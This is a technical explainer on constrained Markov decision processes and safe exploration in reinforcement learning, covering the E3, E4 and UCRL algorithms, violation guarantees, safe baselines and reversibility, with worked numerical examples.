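# Keeping a reinforcement learning agent within a cost budget while it explores: the E3 and UCRL algorithms and their robust extensions

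## Why an agent that learns by trial can overspend its budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Some actions may have a cost the operator wants to limit, such as energy, money, wear on a machine or the risk of a collision. The operator can set a budget for that cost, but the agent may exceed it while still learning what its actions cost. Two families of algorithms, E3 and UCRL, come with proofs about how fast such an agent learns, and both now have versions that also limit the cost it incurs while learning.

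The model behind both is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. Policies can be compared by their total reward over time. This total is often discounted, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

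A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) assigns each state and action a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and sets a budget $d$. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

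### Three ways to add up the cost

"Total cost" has three meanings in this literature, and a claim that an agent is safe can depend on which one its author uses.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) sets a budget for the expected cost of one episode, in which the agent acts for a fixed number of steps before starting again from the same state. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) discounts cost in the same way as reward. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) uses the long-run average cost per step.

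For an agent that spends 0.3 on every step, it hardly matters whether the budget limits the episode total, the discounted total or the long-run average. The total is 3 for an episode of ten steps, 3 with discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.3 on average. The choice matters more when costs are uneven. An accident that costs 1 on the first step adds 1 to both the episode total and the discounted total, but no finite number of such accidents changes the long-run average. An accident fifty steps later adds only about 0.005 to the discounted total as measured from the start. Bossens and Bishop partly address this by applying the budget from the agent's current state, so that a late cost counts for more as the agent gets closer to it.

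Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, noted that a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when reward is averaged but not when it is discounted, because discounting gives the early steps the most weight. The same reasoning applies to overspending.

### Solving the problem when the model is known

Suppose first that the agent knows all the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. In an ordinary MDP, it can then plan backwards, choosing the best action in each state given the values of the states that may follow. Efroni and colleagues point out that this approach, Bellman's principle, may fail once there are constraints. With a budget, whether the agent can take a high-cost action in one state depends on the costs it incurs in all the others.

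The usual way round this is to choose for all states at once. Let $y(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. These shares make up the occupancy measure. Under the average criterion they are plain long-run fractions of steps. Under discounting, $y(s,a)$ is the expected discounted time on the pair multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) puts it, and the factor makes the shares add up to 1. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of the shares, so the whole problem becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

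$$\max_{y \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,y(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{b} y(s',b) = \sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)\ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} y(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,y(s,a) \le d.$$

The first constraint requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the last enforces the budget. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the policy, $\pi(a|s) = y(s,a)/\sum_{a'} y(s,a')$. With discounting, the right-hand side of the first constraint becomes $(1-\gamma)\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and the budget becomes $(1-\gamma)d$. With episodes, each step has its own set of shares. The average version also requires that the long-run shares under any policy not depend on where the agent began, an assumption that *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020)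 states as the model being "unichain".

A policy with a memory cannot do better than the best policy this program finds. The blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof for the discounted case. Any policy, however much of the history it uses, has a set of shares, and the division above turns those shares into a memoryless policy. The shares of both policies satisfy the same bookkeeping equations, which have only one solution once the action probabilities are fixed. The two policies therefore have the same shares, and so the same reward and cost.

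The best policy depends on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP. In the essay's two-state example, the reward favours moving from left to right, while the constraint penalises the move and credits time already spent on the right. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best policy is to stay there with probability 0.75, but if it starts there with probability 0.6, the best policy is to stay with probability one third.

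The division leaves the policy undefined in any state whose share is zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that any choice will do there, since the agent never reaches such a state. A planner with a correct model can rely on this, but a learner whose model is wrong may well reach one of these states, where the linear program has not constrained its actions.

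### Two actions and a budget of 0.3

Suppose a problem has a single state and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and mean cost 0.4, action B has reward 0.2 and cost 0, and the budget is $d = 0.3$ per step. The occupancy measure is then two numbers, the share of steps spent on A, $y_A$, and the share spent on B. The budget requires $0.4\,y_A \le 0.3$, so $y_A$ can be at most 0.75. Since A has the higher reward, the best policy plays it with probability 0.75 and earns $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ per step. Always playing A would earn 1 but overspend by 0.1 per step. The only deterministic policy within budget always plays B and earns 0.2, a quarter of what the best randomised policy earns. Zheng and Ratliff simulated a two-action problem with the same best split, 0.75 to 0.25.

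Randomising helps because the budget applies to the average cost. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) contrasts this with a constraint that must hold at every step, where mixing an unsafe action with a safe one does not help. Individual runs can still cost more than the average. If A costs 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, ten steps of the best policy cost 3 on average but more than 3 in about 35% of runs.

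In a larger problem the policy needs very little randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a 1996 proof by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. This is because, with $S$ states, the linear program has $S+1$ independent constraints besides $y \ge 0$, and it always has an optimal solution with at most that many non-zero shares. Each state the agent visits needs one of these shares, which leaves one for a second action in a single state. Ruling out randomness entirely makes the problem harder, because even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard in general.

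### Why a fixed penalty does not find this policy

Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty on cost can make the agent overspend or give up most of its reward. The agent then maximises $r - \lambda c$ with $\lambda$ fixed, which is an ordinary MDP that any standard algorithm can handle. In the example, A scores $1 - 0.4\lambda$ and B scores 0.2, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 1.9$, A scores 0.24, so the agent always plays A and overspends. At $\lambda = 2.1$, A scores 0.16, so the agent always plays B and gives up three quarters of the reward it could have had.

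At $\lambda = 2$ exactly, every mixture of A and B scores 0.2, so the best policy ties with all the others, including the one that always overspends. Near $d = 0.3$, each extra 0.01 of budget adds 0.02 of reward, so in that sense 2 is the correct weight on cost. Knowing this weight still does not tell the agent which policy to choose. *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) both call the shortcut the "scalarization fallacy". *ReLOAD* allows an exception for thresholds near the extreme of what is achievable. In the example, a budget of 0.4 or more never binds, so $\lambda = 0$ works.

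The failure also occurs in problems with more than one state. Zheng and Ratliff tested a penalised learner on three states, with a budget of 0.2 and a choice between moving on, which earns reward and incurs cost, and staying put. With $\lambda = 1.9$ it learned to move all the time and broke the constraint, and with $\lambda = 2.1$ it learned to stay in one state forever. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a task in which an agent patrols three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two and as much as possible in the other. Tossing a coin between the two available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards makes an agent learn to do so.

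*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests fixed penalties in a task where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. The penalty was subtracted from the reward, with nine lava weights from 0 to 1. Even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum, so the choice among non-zero weights made little difference. The response was more gradual when the terms were combined later in the computation and a second penalty, on battery use, was active, so the abrupt response was probably due in part to the algorithm rather than the problem.

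One fix is to raise $\lambda$ when the agent overspends and lower it when the agent underspends. Suppose each step changes $\lambda$ by $\eta(c - d)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. On average, a play of A raises $\lambda$ by $0.1\eta$ and a play of B lowers it by $0.3\eta$. Once $\lambda$ hovers around 2, these changes must cancel, so the agent plays A three times for each B, which is the right proportion. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021: in the long run, the agent's actions meet the constraints and its reward comes within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the best. But this guarantee holds only while $\lambda$ keeps changing. If the updates stop, the remaining policy typically plays only A or only B. The two 2023 papers improve on this with methods whose final policy converges.

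The agent also overspends at the start. If $\lambda$ begins at 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, it plays A about 200 times before $\lambda$ reaches 2, and it is over budget on each of those steps.

### What changes when the agent does not know the costs

A learner has to estimate the quantities that the linear program takes as given. Kearns and Singh describe the basic dilemma of whether to exploit, by taking the action that looks best so far, or explore, by taking another in the hope of learning something that increases later reward. With a budget, exploring has a second drawback, because the agent has to incur an action's cost to learn what it is. In the example, an agent that only plays B stays within budget but never learns what A is worth or what it costs.

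The agent's total cost depends on how soon it can tell whether playing A all the time is within the budget of 0.3. It can judge this with a confidence interval, a range around an estimate that contains the true value with a stated probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, if costs lie between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ observations differs from the true mean by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to a failure probability $\delta$ gives an interval of half-width $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 plays of A, the half-width is 0.136. If the observed average is 0.4, the interval runs from 0.264 to 0.536, so the agent still cannot rule out that A is within the budget.

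The agent needs about 185 plays to rule that out. By then it has spent 74 in expectation, while the budget allowed 55.5. Even 185 plays is an underestimate, because the interval is valid for only one check, after a number of plays fixed in advance, and a learner checks repeatedly. Zheng and Ratliff use a wider interval that holds for all actions and all times simultaneously. By their formula, the same agent would need roughly 1,360 plays and would overspend by about 136.

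Unknown transitions are worse, because an action may cost nothing itself but lead to a state where every action has a high cost. If the agent can't be reset, trying such an action once may be enough to overspend the budget. Bossens and Bishop represent this uncertainty with an uncertainty set, the set of transition models that the data and prior knowledge do not rule out. One version contains every distribution $P$ over next states with $\|P - \hat P\|_1 \le \psi$, where $\hat P$ is the estimate and the left side adds up the absolute differences over all next states. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.2 chance of landing in a state that costs 1, and $\psi = 0.2$. Shifting 0.1 of probability from one next state to another changes two entries by 0.1 each, so the true chance may be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected cost of landing in that state has the same range, which can be the difference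 between staying comfortably within the budget and having no margin left.

The two families use this uncertainty differently. E3 (Kearns and Singh, 2002) sorts states into known and unknown according to how often the agent has tried each action there, and computes separate policies for exploring and exploiting. E4, by Bossens and Bishop, adds the budget and a policy for escaping from unknown states before the cost gets too high. UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) plans over all the models its confidence intervals allow and acts as if the most favourable were true, a bias that Bossens and Bishop consider likely to be unsafe. Constrained versions of UCRL2 keep this bias to different degrees. Efroni and colleagues are optimistic about both reward and cost and accept some overspending during learning, while Zheng and Ratliff are optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost.

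## Deciding what is guaranteed and what must be known beforehand

Proofs that a learning agent stays within its budget can establish quite different guarantees. To compare them, let $C_k$ be the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in episode $k$, out of $K$ episodes. In the earlier two-action example, with ten steps per episode, an agent that always plays A has $C_k = 4$ and one that always plays B has $C_k = 0$. The budget is $d = 3$ per episode.

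### From cancelled overspending to a limit at every step

The weakest guarantee limits the signed cumulative violation,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d),$$

in which cheap episodes cancel dear ones. Suppose the agent plays A throughout one episode, on half the steps of the next, and so on in turn. Six episodes then cost 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2. The differences from the budget are +1 and −1 by turns, so they sum to zero although half the episodes overspend. The agent could keep this up forever. It could also save up first, since 100 episodes of B alone would pay for 300 episodes of A alone.

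This may be acceptable for an electricity bill. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two cases where it is not: in power grids, violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and in automated anaesthesia, a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

A stronger guarantee counts only the overspending:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} [C_k - d]_+ \le \tilde O(\sqrt{K}), \qquad [x]_+ = \max(x, 0).$$

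The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The alternating agent fails this test, because its positive violation reaches 500 after 1,000 episodes. A bound of exactly $\sqrt K$ would allow a total violation of 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the total could keep growing while the average per episode shrank. Efroni and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for their two algorithms based on linear programming. For the two that adjust a penalty $\lambda$ during learning, they could bound only the signed sum.

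The hidden factors matter in practice. The bound for the linear programming algorithms is $\tilde O(\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K})$, with $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode, $\mathcal{N}$ possible transitions and $K$ episodes. If there are 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and every action can lead to any state, then $\mathcal{N} = 200$ and the bound is about $4{,}500\sqrt K$, even without the constants and logarithms. An agent with a budget of 3 can't overspend by more than 7 in a ten-step episode, or $7K$ in total, and the bound is larger than that until roughly 400,000 episodes have passed.

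Some algorithms keep the total violation below a fixed number however large $K$ is, but the total may be the signed sum. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound on the signed sum for an agent that knows no safe policy. The fixed number can also be very large. In that paper it grows like $H^5S^3/(d-c_0)^2$ times the number of actions, where $c_0$ is the cost of some safe policy. In the problem above, with $c_0 = 2$, this is about 200 million before constants and logarithms, and an agent overspending by 7 every episode would take nearly 29 million episodes to reach it.

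Zuo, Wang and He improved on this in 2026 with an algorithm called FlexDOME, whose positive violation grows no faster than a power of $\log K$. It plans with a budget tighter than the real one and relaxes it as the estimates improve. The margin must shrink no faster than the estimation error, because staying under budget in one episode can't make up for exceeding it in another. The agent doesn't need a safe policy to start from, but it does need a figure for how far under budget some policy stays. The drawback is higher regret, of order $K^{5/6}$ rather than the usual $\sqrt K$. At a million episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000.

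None of these guarantees rules out overspending in a particular episode. For that, the proof has to cover every policy the agent uses:

$$\Pr\left(C_k \le d \text{ for every } k \le K\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved this for an agent that starts with a safe baseline policy. The failure probability $\delta$ applies to the whole learning process. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one deployment in twenty may include a policy that exceeds the budget, and the theorem does not limit by how much. The most recent result, from Zuo and Stradi's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), achieves the same safety when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, with additional regret that grows as the baseline's slack shrinks.

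A guarantee of "zero violation" sometimes applies only to the final policy. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) guarantee zero violation for the policy their algorithm returns at the end, but they measure violation during learning by the signed sum.

The strictest limit requires $c(s,a)$ to stay below a threshold at every step, for every state and action the agent goes through. With a threshold of 0.3, an agent could never play A, whose mean cost is 0.4. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that a saving at one step can't offset an excess at another. But that work allows violations during exploration and bounds their sum, so a reader has to check both when a limit applies and how much violation the guarantee allows.

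A limit at every step also forces the agent to look ahead. For example, a car still on the road may be going too fast for the next bend. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that satisfy the constraints now from those that will keep satisfying them under the agent's policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also counts a state as unsafe if every action there could lead to an unsafe state at the next step, so a safe policy must avoid it even if the state itself has no cost.

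### The cost of a single run

All these formulas limit the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. In the example, about 35% of episodes do so under the best policy.

Bossens and Bishop suggest that users of E4 who care about single runs plan with a budget of $d - 3S_C$ instead of $d$, where $S_C$ is the standard deviation of a run's cost. If costs follow a normal distribution, a run then exceeds $d$ with a probability of about 0.1%. If nothing is known about the distribution, the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality still limits the chance of a cost $k$ or more standard deviations above the mean to $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 10% for $k = 3$. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would require a margin of about 32 standard deviations.

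In the example, the margin takes up most of the budget. With A on 75% of steps, the standard deviation $S_C$ is 1.45, so three standard deviations alone exceed the budget of 3. The agent has to cut A to about 16% of its steps before the mean (0.65) plus three standard deviations (2.34) fits. It then exceeds the budget in about 0.27% of episodes, twice what the normal curve predicts, and its reward falls from 8 per episode to 3.3. Even with a risk of 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one overspend in 1,000 independent runs is 63%.

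Sometimes the correction cannot work. Bossens and Bishop give an example with a discount factor of 0.98, costs of at most 1 and a budget of 25. If $S_C$ is unknown, its general bound is $0.5/(1-0.98) = 25$, and the corrected budget would be −50. They say that E4 was not designed for limits on single runs, and that a user in this case needs a different algorithm.

An agent that keeps count of its costs can do much better. Let it play A until it has incurred a cost of 1 three times and then switch to B. No episode can cost more than 3, the average cost is 2.78, and the reward is about 7.6, close to the 8 of the best policy under the average budget. Memory helps here because the budget limits each run rather than the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) studies such limits, requiring damage along a run to stay below a set amount with probability one, and finds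 that policies that ignore past damage are inadequate. To use this strategy, the agent must know that A never costs more than 1 at a time and that B costs nothing.

### Why a safe start needs prior knowledge

Suppose an episode consists of one step with two actions, left and right. One costs 1 and the other costs 0, the budget is 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Any algorithm's first policy goes left with some probability $q$ that cannot depend on which action is costly. Its expected cost is $q$ if left is the costly action and $1-q$ if right is. One of these is at least 0.5, so the first policy exceeds the budget in at least one of the two cases. Drawing the policy at random doesn't help, because no policy is within budget in both cases. With ten actions, of which one costs 0 and the rest cost 1, the worst-case expected cost is at least 0.9.

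Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, draw the same conclusion for CMDPs and therefore assume a safe baseline policy. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a version without a separate cost, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. It can neither safely try an untried action nor safely ignore it. They group the possible solutions into three kinds: assume that the agent can recover from any error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

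Without any of these, an agent can still limit the damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that detects every unsafe action in a finite expected number of rounds. The agent must experience some unsafe events to do so, and faster detection means discarding more safe actions.

Knowing some safe actions may not be enough for learning either. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes a case where taking the known safe actions reveals nothing about the others, and any of the others could be unsafe as far as the learner can tell. The learner can then never try them, and it loses at least a fixed amount of reward in every round.

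### What the operator can supply

Safe baseline policies get round this problem when their slack is known and costs are bounded. In an episode of ten steps, no policy costs more than 10 if each step costs at most 1. The agent can therefore use an untested policy with probability $p$ and the baseline otherwise, as long as

$$(1-p)\,c_0 + 10\,p \le d.$$

With $c_0 = 2$ and $d = 3$, $p$ can be as high as 1/8. With no slack ($c_0 = d$), $p$ must be zero. This keeps the cost within budget only in expectation, because an episode that uses the untested policy may still cost 10. If a single action can do unlimited damage, no positive $p$ can guarantee that even the expected cost stays within budget.

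Huang and colleagues list several sources for a baseline. Many engineering systems already run on a policy their operators have verified as safe, such as the rules of a driving system or the settings experts choose for a cellular network. Otherwise, an operator can train a policy to imitate an expert, or optimise one until its cost is low enough, though optimising can itself exceed the budget unless it uses a simulator or old data. The operator also needs a figure for $c_0$, but Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound, which can be estimated from past episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with costs between 0 and 10, about 600 logged episodes are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true mean is no more than 0.5 above the observed one. The 5% chance of error is in addition to $\delta$.

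A bound on the cost of a single step is often easy to find. Bossens and Bishop mention costs that represent a limited resource, such as energy or money, or a physical force, such as torque.

E4 also needs some known states to start from, which could come from earlier operation. In Bossens and Bishop's ten-by-ten grid example, the agent starts with nine known cells along one wall. The agent has no data on states it has never visited, so an expert has to specify what might happen there, for instance that a move goes where intended at least 90% of the time. If moves actually fail more than 10% of the time, the safety proof no longer applies.

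Finally, E4 and UCRL2 assume a limited diameter, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable number of steps. A single trap with no way out makes the diameter infinite. Nobody can measure the diameter before exploring, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the layout or the physics, for example that the agent can reverse every move.

### Being able to return

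The objection that real systems do have traps is an old one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that E3 and similar methods assume the agent can reach any state from any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. They proposed to define safety as the ability to return. Someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy for which

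$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to its home state})\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about the transition model as well as chance. (Moldovan and Abbeel write $\delta$ for the whole right-hand side, so their $\delta = 0.98$ is a failure probability of 0.02 here.)

Three simpler definitions of safety fail. Forbidding certain states or actions does not work, because a safe and an unsafe policy may use the same ones and differ only in how often they do. It is also not enough that a way back exists in every model the agent considers possible. If the way back is on the left in one model and on the right in another, the agent may not know which to take. Planning with the average of the models fails too. If a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, then in the average model each push opens it with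 probability one half, so an agent that keeps pushing seems certain to get through.

Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard under their definition. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans in the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the transitions are uncertain. This gives a return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. The algorithm then finds the exploration policy by solving a CMDP that uses this bound in its constraint. The penalty makes the agent overcautious. In one grid world, the algorithm overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

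Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, where it could drive down steep slopes but not back up. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its map in 15,000 steps. Without a safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With a required return probability of 0.98 it scored 7,680, and with 0.70 it scored 35,975, so caution can improve exploration where there are traps. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as one with no safety condition, even with a required return probability of 0.98.

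*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar guarantee with less computation, for an agent that starts from a known safe set in a deterministic world. An agent that can return may still incur a high cost on the way, so E4's escape policy must get it back within a set cost.

### Being able to do nothing

Some agents have an action that is always safe, such as staying put or handing over to a person. For others, whether such an action is safe depends on the situation. A helicopter, for example, can safely switch off just above the ground but not at altitude.

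Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask how much an agent can learn with such a fallback. In each round, the agent sees an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work at one familiar input, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

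An agent provably needs caution when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, because an agent that always commits in the first round can then have infinite expected regret. Caution also has a provable limit, because an agent that uses the safe fallback can't learn when committing would have been better. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar one. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, while in the other it earns $1 - LT$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, an agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. If the worlds are equally likely, either agent has an expected regret of about 500 or more, and this grows in proportion to $T$.

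The solution again relies on experience carrying over from familiar cases. When inputs come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a certain distance of the familiar input, and its average regret per round goes to zero.

If no such fallback exists, someone may be able to help, like the backup driver in an autonomous car. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks a mentor what to do whenever a state is unlike those it has seen. Its average regret relative to the mentor and how often it asks both go to zero, even if some errors are irreversible. Progress can be slow when states have many features. With ten features, the regret bound grows as $T^{21/22}$, so, ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls only by about half after a million steps.

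## How E3 explores by sorting states into known and unknown

E3 stands for Explicit Explore or Exploit. Kearns and Singh presented it in a 1998 conference paper and gave the full proofs in a 2002 article of the same title. Earlier guarantees for learning in a general MDP held only in the limit. For example, Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without building a model, finds the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but the theorem doesn't specify how to do so or how long the agent will take to act well. Kearns and Singh proved that an E3 agent acts well after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. They assumed that the agent can observe which state it is in, and that there are few enough states to visit each one many times. E3 considers only reward and has no cost budget.

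### How far ahead the agent plans

A discounted total has infinitely many terms, but the later ones hardly matter. After $T$ steps, all the remaining rewards together add at most $r_{\max}\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest mean reward for a step. This remainder is at most $\epsilon$ once $T$ reaches the horizon time,

$$T = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{r_{\max}}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

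With $\gamma = 0.98$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this is $50 \times \ln 50 = 195.6$, so the agent plans 196 steps ahead. Rewards beyond that point contribute at most 2% of the largest possible total, which is 50. Cutting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 lengthens the horizon only to 311 steps.

Average reward has no such horizon, because a policy may take a long time to reach its long-run average. Suppose the agent starts in a state with no reward and at each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving permanently to a state that gives reward. Even an agent that knows this needs about 1,000 steps to start collecting reward. For average reward, Kearns and Singh therefore take $T$ to be a mixing time, the number of steps after which a policy's average return stays close to its long-run value, and compare the agent only with policies that settle within $T$ steps. If nobody knows a suitable $T$, the agent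 can run the algorithm with $T = 1$, then 2, then 3, and so on, while keeping the total number of steps polynomial.

### Balanced wandering and the two plans

At first every state is unknown. On its first visit to a state the agent takes any action, and on later visits it takes the one it has tried least often there. This is balanced wandering. The agent records the rewards and next states, and uses their averages and frequencies as its estimates. A state becomes known when the agent has tried every action there at least $m_{\text{known}}$ times, where

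$$m_{\text{known}} = O\!\left(\left(\frac{STG}{\epsilon}\right)^{4} \mathrm{Var}_{\max} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $G$ is the largest possible $T$-step return, and $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is the largest reward variance. The $O$ hides a constant.

If a state needs $m$ visits to become known, then at least one state is known after $S(m-1)+1$ steps of wandering, and all of them are known after $Sm$ steps. "Known" means only that the estimates are probably accurate, so a state in which every action has a high cost becomes known in the same way as any other.

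When the agent reaches a known state, it plans with a model restricted to the set of known states, $\mathcal{K}$. Transitions between known states keep their probabilities. All other transitions lead to a single extra state $s_0$, which pays nothing and which the agent can never leave. Call this restricted model $M_{\mathcal{K}}$. The agent has only an estimate of it, $\hat M_{\mathcal{K}}$, on which it computes two plans:

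- The exploitation policy earns the most reward in $\hat M_{\mathcal{K}}$ over $T$ steps.
- The exploration policy has the highest chance of reaching $s_0$ within $T$ steps. To find it, the agent keeps the same transitions but sets the reward to $r_{\max}$ in $s_0$ and to zero everywhere else.

Value iteration computes both policies by working backwards from the last step, which takes on the order of $S^2T$ operations. The best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain, so the policies may change from step to step.

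If the agent knows the best achievable return, it exploits whenever the exploitation policy's return is within $\epsilon/2$ of that value. In the discounted version, it then stops learning and outputs that policy. If the exploitation policy's return is not close enough, the agent follows the exploration policy for up to $T$ steps and starts wandering again as soon as it enters an unknown state.

When the agent doesn't know the best return, as is usually the case, it checks the exploration policy first and follows it whenever that policy's chance of reaching $s_0$ is above $\epsilon/(2G)$. As a result, the agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest a more balanced alternative, exploring with a probability that falls over time, such as $1/t$ after $t$ steps.

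### How accurate the model has to be

Both plans rely on estimates, so the proof has to limit how much an error in the model can change a policy's value. This is the purpose of the simulation lemma. Suppose every estimated transition probability and mean reward is within $\alpha$ of its true value. If $\alpha = O\big((\epsilon/(STG))^2\big)$, then for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$,

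$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $V_\pi$ is the discounted return in the true model and $\hat V_\pi$ the return in the estimated one.

The square comes from how the proof handles rare transitions. The probability of a $T$-step path is a product of $T$ transition probabilities, so relative errors matter more than absolute ones. An error of 0.001 makes little difference to a probability of 0.5 but can double a probability of 0.001. Kearns and Singh therefore choose a threshold $\beta$ and treat transitions with probability $\beta$ or less separately. Each state has at most $S$ of these rare transitions for a given action, so the agent makes one within $T$ steps with probability at most $\beta ST$. Paths that include a rare transition contribute at most $\beta STG$ to the return. To keep this below $\epsilon$, $\beta$ must be of order $\epsilon/(STG)$.

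Every other transition has a relative error of at most $\alpha/\beta$. Over $T$ steps these errors compound to about $T\alpha/\beta$ and change the return by about $TG\alpha/\beta$. This change must also stay below $\epsilon$. Both conditions hold if $\beta = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ is of order $(\epsilon/(STG))^2$.

With ten states, $T = 196$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $G = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 50$, the ratio $STG/\epsilon$ is 98,000 and the permitted error is about $10^{-10}$. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so $m_{\text{known}}$ contains a fourth power. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would have to try each action about $9 \times 10^{19}$ times.

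The permitted error is this small mostly because of the proof, not the problem itself. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, proved a version for average reward that allows an error $\alpha$ of up to $\epsilon/(STr_{\max})$ in each transition probability. They replace the true model with the estimated one at the first step, then at the second, and so on. Each replacement changes the path probabilities by at most $S\alpha$ in total, so all $T$ replacements change them by at most $ST\alpha$, and rare transitions need no separate treatment. In the example, an error of 1 in a total of 50 corresponds to 0.02 in average reward. The permitted error is then about $10^{-5}$, which is 98,000 times larger than before.

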